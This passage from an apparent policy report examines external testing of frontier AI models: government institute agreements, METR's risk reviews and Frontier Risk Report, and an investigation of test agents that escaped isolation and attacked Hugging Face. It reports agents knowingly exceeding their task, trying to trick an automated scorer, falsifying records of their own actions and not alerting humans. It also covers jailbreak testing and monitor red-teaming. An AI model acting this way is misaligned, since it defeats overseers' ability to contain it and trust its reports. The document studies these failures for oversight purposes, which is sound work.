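The link between pledges and later law is much clearer for safety frameworks than for outside testing. Companies promised external red-teaming in 2023, softened the promise at Seoul with "as appropriate" and "if at all", and in 2026 made a firm promise about a different and possibly easier kind of review. The National Law Review suggests that Congress could still turn the Accord into law by adding minimum standards for auditors' independence, testing methods, reporting, confidentiality and repairs. If Congress enacted the four layers without such standards, every frontier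 developer would have to undergo an audit but could still decide how thorough its own audit would be.

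## Testing agreements with the US and UK government institutes

The public pledges let each developer choose its own testers. An agreement with a government institute names the institute as the tester and provides for it to receive the developer's models, often before release. These agreements are also voluntary. Neither the US nor the UK institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, and neither can block a release, even if testing finds serious problems.

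### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small office inside the federal standards agency NIST, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on measuring capabilities and reducing risks, and would suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. The announcement does not oblige developers to act on these suggestions or to wait for them before releasing a model.

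NIST published this summary but not the memoranda. The summary outlines scope and access but leaves out how long before a launch the institute receives a model, which models count as "major", who decides what to publish, and what happens after a bad finding. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer has kept to its agreement. For example, if the developer of the imagined chatbot gave the institute two days to look for virus protocols, they would not know whether the agreement allowed that.

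The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its main work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not specify which clauses changed, but it gives more detail about the testing than the 2024 announcement did. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

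CAISI did this with few resources and an insecure position. Congress has not given it permanent legal standing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The administration removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because officials disliked his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His replacement resigned within months.

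### The British arrangements

The UK founded its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a chatbot's advice on growing a virus would work, an evaluator needs to know what does work, and governments have reason to keep some of that knowledge secret.

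Developers were slow to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had yet to let the UK institute test a model before release, although they had backed government testing at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. Access later improved, and the British AI minister said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had tested over 30 models (Narayan, 2025). Microsoft has since signed an agreement with the institute, and Google DeepMind has expanded its existing one.

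OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the UK institute several kinds of access, almost none of which testers in a public bounty program get. From May 2025 the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, "helpful-only" models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also turned off individual protections on request and suspended its system for banning accounts.

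The two teams met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to fix product settings, change how it enforced its policies and retrain some of its classifiers. According to OpenAI, the institute believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before that user found one.

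That account comes from the company whose safeguards were tested, and it doesn't include attack success rates from the start and end of testing. Still, the repeated rounds had a clear advantage over a single test before launch, because the institute could check whether each fix worked.

### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's specialists early access so they could learn how the system was built. The specialists then red-teamed the released version and found two previously unreported flaws. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the customer on other websites where the customer was logged in.

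CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections would block them. After further work, it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. It reported the problem to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The result supports the case for outside testing, since OpenAI had tested the product itself and missed both flaws. It also depended on persistence, because an evaluator with only a few days might have stopped at the first conclusion and reported two harmless bugs. But early access did not keep the flaws out of the released product, which customers were already using when CAISI tested it. OpenAI does not say how many attempts the 50 percent figure is based on, so the true success rate could be well above or below it.

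### The British institute's Zero Energy test

In a test published in December 2026, the UK institute measured what models could do without their safeguards. It built a simulated network for a fictional company, Zero Energy, that does commercially sensitive research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defenses. The network had no deliberate route for the attacker to find, though earlier simulations of this kind can include one. Each model started with a connection to the network and no login details. The institute told each model only to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

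Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the test to last much longer, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The same report says GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50, which may describe a single fast run.

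The institute listed several reasons for caution. The network had automated protection but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack, and the institute had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The simulation lacked the cloud services that most real companies use. OpenAI added that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards against risky requests for help with cyberattacks.

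The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any prediction about real companies. All three faced the same simulation, and only the newer two completed it. The test cannot show how often they would break into a company whose staff were watching. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, but it still told British organizations to reassess their defenses. A public institute can turn a test result into such advice even when it has no authority over the developer.

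### What changed in 2026

The US government had begun to set up a separate testing process before the summer's incidents. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participating developers are to give the government any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The White House completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

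In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On August 3, the British institute told OpenAI that in government testing, models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the limits of a routine cyber evaluation. This had happened inside controlled simulations. OpenAI said it would work with institutes and other evaluators on stricter testing practices and set up clearer ways to report such incidents. Testing agreements have usually focused on what an evaluator may see, but an evaluator running a capable model without safeguards also needs to contain the model and know whom to call if containment fails.

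The US responded with voluntary guidance. In October, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices for developers and others who train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists measures such as limiting agents' access to other systems, building ways to stop agents quickly, and using independent external auditors. The practices also cover notifying the government after an incident.

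British access changed the most. Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's September 1 launch, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An American official said this policy applied to every new frontier model and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before allies received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of such a request or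 on its own initiative.

The White House dropped the restriction after 17 days. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. So a testing agreement between a developer and a foreign institute can fail even if both want to keep it. Later in October, the British government announced another £120 million for the institute. The money will pay for more testing but cannot secure access to the models.

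### What draws developers in and what holds them back

The most straightforward benefit to developers is expertise. CAISI's specialists found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI says one reason it takes part is access to governments' national security knowledge. A developer cannot easily hire people with current knowledge of classified threats, and anyone it did hire could not share that knowledge with colleagues.

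Cooperation also earns goodwill, which may help a developer argue that stricter rules are unnecessary. Varghese, in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, noted that the 2024 agreements came as California's legislature was about to vote on a broad AI bill. The three companies that joined in May 2026 signed a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory review before release. The order that followed made review voluntary, and in it the president expressly disclaimed any power to require licenses for AI models. This timing fits the idea that agreements protect developers from regulation, but it does not show that they signed for that reason or that signing worked. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note, explains the weaker order differently, saying that Trump rejected an earlier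 draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

Developers that sell to the government have an obvious reason to let it test their models, though there is little evidence that testing wins contracts. Anthropic had one of the two oldest testing agreements when the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Trump and his defense secretary also planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement, so it presumably saw some benefit in keeping it besides government sales.

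Delay is the clearest drawback. Thirty days is a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for government review. Sharing also creates a risk of leaks. An outsider who obtained a helpful-only model, or the design of a developer's safeguards, could do more damage than one who bought the finished product. Each additional agency involved in a test adds people who might lose or misuse that material.

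A developer may also worry about what the government will do with the results. Trump's AI Action Plan tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Skadden expects that the voluntary framework could lay the foundation for more substantial oversight. In another parliamentary answer, Narayan (2026) described the British institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions, which could include new laws. A developer that provides evidence for a rule will have to obey it, just like competitors that provided none.

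The US government can also act without a new law. In 2026, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from supplying its latest models to foreign nationals. A speaker in the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI cannot block a release, but developers have to consider that other parts of the same government can restrict one.

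### Can the institutes publish unwelcome results?

The British institute's Zero Energy report shows that the institute can publish alarming results about a partner's current model. The report named the models, gave the cost of each attack, and came out two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. The institute's access had been in doubt less than two months earlier, so the report is some evidence that the dispute had not made it timid. But developers may not much mind this kind of result. A report that a model can do difficult cyber work unaided also advertises the model's ability, and OpenAI could reply that its public version has safeguards.

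A report that the safeguards themselves fail would be harder to publish. The public knows the details of the ChatGPT Agent flaws and the biological safeguard tests largely because OpenAI described them, after making fixes, in a post about how well the collaboration had gone. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Customers cannot learn from such a total which products had the flaws or whether the developers fixed them.

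No institute in these cases published a serious, unrepaired weakness over a developer's objection. That does not prove that the institutes give in to pressure, since publishing such a weakness could help attackers. A better test would be whether an institute could announce, without technical details, that a developer had refused to fix a dangerous flaw. Because the 2024 American memoranda are secret, outsiders do not know whether they would allow such an announcement.

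CAISI provides the strongest reason for doubt. It stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought closer ties could bring CAISI more money and influence.

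The Associated Press did not establish why publication stopped. CAISI's access had grown in May, and OpenAI had publicly asked for the institute to receive more money and support, so developers had not cut it off. The obstacle may therefore lie within the government. An official who wants American companies to lead the world in AI might see a damaging report on one of them as a problem, even if the company had agreed to its publication.

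British oversight also has gaps. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the institute and waited almost two months for confirmation.

Legislation could give an institute the right to test models and publish its findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that without such legislation, the UK's AI Security Institute will continue to rely on developers' goodwill. They recommend that it also do work that does not require early access, such as building testing tools and supporting private evaluators. The institute already gets evidence that no developer can withdraw by testing open-weight models. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. However, such results arrive months after the release of the first model with the same abilities.

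## METR's Frontier Risk Report and the contracts that preceded it

Private evaluators were testing unreleased models before Britain or the United States had an institute to do it. Their contracts usually let the developer decide what they could publish. METR's contracts are the easiest to follow because METR describes many of their terms in its reports. Between 2023 and 2026, METR gained more access and, with some exceptions, more control over publication.

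### Pre-release testing from 2023 to 2025

The oldest entry on METR's list of evaluations, from March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Claude. METR was then a team inside a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI let the team use several early versions of GPT-4 but not fine-tune them. OpenAI did not provide the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at some kinds of problems. The team worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release.

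Some people nevertheless took METR for an auditor. METR wrote in response that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots of what an audit might involve, and these had not provided meaningful oversight.

Access improved over the next two years. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Some testers also got versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning found many cases of cheating but also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such answers matter because reading a model's reasoning reveals little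 if the developer trained that reasoning to look innocent.

Developers kept much more control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with testers. Testers may use their work in noncommercial research, but must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review lets OpenAI dispute the findings themselves, which a narrow confidentiality review would not, and the approval clause lets it block publication if the tester disagrees.

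The contracts also define confidential information broadly enough to include their own terms and anything the tester produces with an unreleased model. If a red-teamer got a virus protocol from the imagined chatbot a week before launch, she could not publish the result without approval or tell readers which clause prohibits it. One excerpt makes exceptions for results from a publicly released version and for most information more than two years old. Under those terms, she could repeat the test after launch and publish the new result. She could not do this with a helpful-only model, which the developer never releases. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they name the parties differently, so they probably come from more than one contract and some testers may not have these exceptions.

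OpenAI pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after OpenAI reviewed them. Evaluators can therefore get approval, but outsiders cannot count the reports that OpenAI blocked or that evaluators never submitted.

### METR's reviews of developers' risk assessments

An evaluator can also examine the developer's own argument that a model is safe. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight models. It ran experiments to find out whether an attacker could retrain them to reach a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments, so OpenAI asked METR and others to critique its methods instead. It then published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the rest, which let readers judge the rejections.

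Anthropic gave METR a larger role. In 2025 the company wrote its first sabotage risk report, in which it argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, asked follow-up questions, and obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions. METR's questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

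METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

In its review of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, "but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. It doubted Anthropic's alignment tests most, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a reviewer working before release would not have had.

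METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to reveal much, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

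METR reviewed both the original and an updated version of Anthropic's argument, and told readers to prefer its review of the original. Otherwise, a developer could correct the criticized passages and leave the public with only the milder second review. Readers still could not check everything METR had relied on. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's argument depended substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

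In March 2026 a METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, red-teaming some of the tools the company uses to monitor its AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, though METR thought it would be very hard for the models of the time to defeat the monitoring. A member of Anthropic's staff had proposed the project, which makes it an early example of a developer inviting an embedded assessment.

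### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR had argued since January 2025 that testing only before release misses the dangers of internal use. Its next project therefore examined companies instead of single products. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published the results on May 19. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements.

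METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure. Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning, and METR ran its own tests on the models. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR combined this with public evidence and findings from the three weeks inside Anthropic.

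METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company reviewed its report and decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after that. It sent the companies a draft one week before publication, telling them that this was a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

So the companies controlled much of the evidence but had no editorial control over the conclusions. If the imagined developer had taken part, it could have forbidden METR to mention that the developer's alarms were often switched off at weekends, but it could not have made METR write that the alarms were reliable. METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit certain reports for approval.

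Other agreements kept the older terms. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected later work to have different terms, since Anthropic had just announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The new terms took some bargaining. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

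### What METR concluded

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

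On means, METR found that agents could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On motive, it found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain lasting power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behavior, though its quality varied.

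The evidence about capabilities is the strongest, since METR ran many of the tests itself. The evidence about opportunity depends more on what the companies reported. For example, METR thought monitoring a model's written reasoning would probably work, partly because the companies said they did not deliberately train that reasoning to look readable. METR could do little to verify this without inspecting the training.

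The conclusion also applied only for a short time. METR published it about nine weeks after the assessment ended, and expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A company-wide assessment is easier to repeat on a schedule than one tied to a product launch, and METR designed this one with repetition in mind.

### Why a joint exercise may be easier to accept

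If a developer submits to review alone and the evaluator finds weak monitoring, journalists and customers will associate the problem with that company, even if its competitors' monitoring is worse. METR's main conclusion in the Frontier Risk Report instead concerned internal agents at all four companies. Participants could have their unpublished information anonymized, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. In a joint review, each company also knows that its main competitors are giving up staff time and secrets too.

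The pilot made joining even safer by letting any company leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its unpublished information. A company could therefore read METR's private report about itself before deciding whether to stay. This probably gave developers who were unsure what METR would find a strong reason to join, though the companies' actual reasons for taking part are not public.

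However, the option to leave silently weakens the result. If six developers had joined and the two with the worst monitoring had left after reading their private reports, the public would have seen an accurate report on the other four and might have mistaken it for a picture of the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under the terms the public would not have been told if it had.

For the same reason, it is unclear whether any developer refused to take part. METR named the four participants but did not say whether it had invited others. *Featured Research* lists Amazon alongside the four as a company with which METR has piloted risk assessments, and xAI has given METR access and tokens. But METR may not have invited either company to this exercise, so their absence is not evidence that they declined.

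### What the public report left out

METR was open about its compromises. It told readers about a redaction only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it described as a subjective judgment. Under this standard, it did not have to disclose that the companies' review had removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims.

METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. An evaluator should drop claims it cannot defend, but METR may have demanded stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. Readers cannot check this because they cannot see the omitted claims.

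Despite these limits, someone who wants to know whether AI agents in early 2026 posed a serious risk of escaping control gets a direct answer from specialists who had seen evidence from four companies. But the report offers very little help to a customer choosing between those companies or a regulator deciding which one to inspect first. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

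### The follow-up at Anthropic

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It lists a second risk assessment for August to October, but those dates match a study that covered only Anthropic. METR's *Updates* up to November 5 include no second report covering several companies, so nobody can yet compare the four companies over time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. This affects safety because faster development gives people less time to find and fix a model's dangerous behavior before the next model arrives. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers.

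METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the estimate's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and its best guess was that help from AI explained most of the change. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within 12 months, although its view had shifted during the study and it might have missed one. It also warned that the speedup might not extend beyond well-specified tasks, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

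METR also checked these findings against Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the report's public version had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that had seen only that version would have had trouble reaching this judgment.

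The study also showed that a developer accepting review on its own risks bad publicity. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) put the company's name and its chief executive's apparent inconsistency in the headline, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had accepted that risk, but when METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

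METR had a stronger right to describe redactions here than in the four-company pilot. It could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether the findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning, and METR said the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

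Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for redacting the specific techniques behind the speedup, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead over competitors.

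*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had given the opposing view six weeks earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued that nobody can yet audit the risk of losing control of AI the way an accountant audits a company's books, because developers do not make standardized claims that outsiders could verify and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. In her view, good standards will have to come from researchers arguing over the evidence, which they cannot do if an evaluator publishes only its verdict.

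Her argument is convincing for a field this young, but it does not require publishing every technique. A second evaluator could read METR's full report under the same confidentiality terms and say publicly whether it agreed. That would test METR's judgment without helping a competitor, though other researchers would still lack the evidence they need to develop better methods.

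## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI

Two months after METR published its Frontier Risk Report, AI agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies the report covered, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, but from July 8, 2026, agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. About 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on July 13. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and told the public on July 21. California later sued over the incident.

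### How two days became six

METR publicly called for outside investigations of such incidents before announcing one of its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally led by independent researchers. METR published its post on July 28, reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, and began work at OpenAI's offices that evening, so the two had presumably been talking for some time. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for the analysis and limited the dates they could examine.

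The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), includes the terms. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined Cotra and her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk as a contractor. OpenAI offered two days on site and seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's post, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

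In its post, METR had also proposed asking whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agreement excluded all three questions, along with OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done but not judge how well OpenAI had managed them.

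On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning. In its report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. OpenAI invited the team back on August 5 and 6 to answer those questions and run more experiments. The team then learned that OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could miss agents that had helped in other ways. In its second report, the team pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back again on August 15 and 16. This time OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team already had some of them.

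The extra days changed the findings. Until the third visit, the team thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project. They then learned that it was part of the names of two agents, one of which had assigned work to many of the others. The drafts probably gave the investigators some leverage, since a published complaint about missing data would have reflected badly on OpenAI. But the investigators had no right to return, so OpenAI could have declined to invite them back.

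### Money, missing access and redactions

As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models, in this case worth an estimated $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth.

About 95 percent of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that the team could not run. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented an obvious experiment. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the team could have tested whether the model still cheated on similar tasks that it could solve. The team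 also had to request data from OpenAI because it could not search the company's infrastructure itself, and requesting data is harder without knowing what exists.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but could not rule it out. They thought the investigation would have been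 impossible in the time available without AI help.

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement, and nearly everything about the incident was nonpublic. The team's main protection was a statement at the top of the report about whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. According to the statement, it had not. OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100, so the team paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases.

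The investigators also edited the report in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call the report independent, because future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Access does depend on that goodwill, but the report contains a good deal that OpenAI would be unlikely to have chosen to publicize, including a detailed list of what the investigators could not check.

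### What the evidence supported

The findings about scale are the best supported. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. To test whether the transcripts covered the right agents, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

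There is also strong evidence that agents understood they were exceeding their task. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, and a few limited what they did, but most carried on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

Wijk and colleagues were less certain about why the agents attacked. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. An AI classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour supported this. It found that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. But 89 of the 100 showed some interest in solutions or those records, and nobody had time to check the classification carefully. Stronger evidence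 is that agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but still wanted information about the scorer because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answer.

In at least 96 transcripts, an agent falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about deceiving people. The team warned that its searches could have missed rare but more serious deception, and that a successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

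The team could not determine from the evidence whether other models had played a small part, or what agents did with the administrator rights they obtained over one of OpenAI's internal systems. It did not examine whether the same agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, because that was out of scope.

### Where OpenAI's report differs

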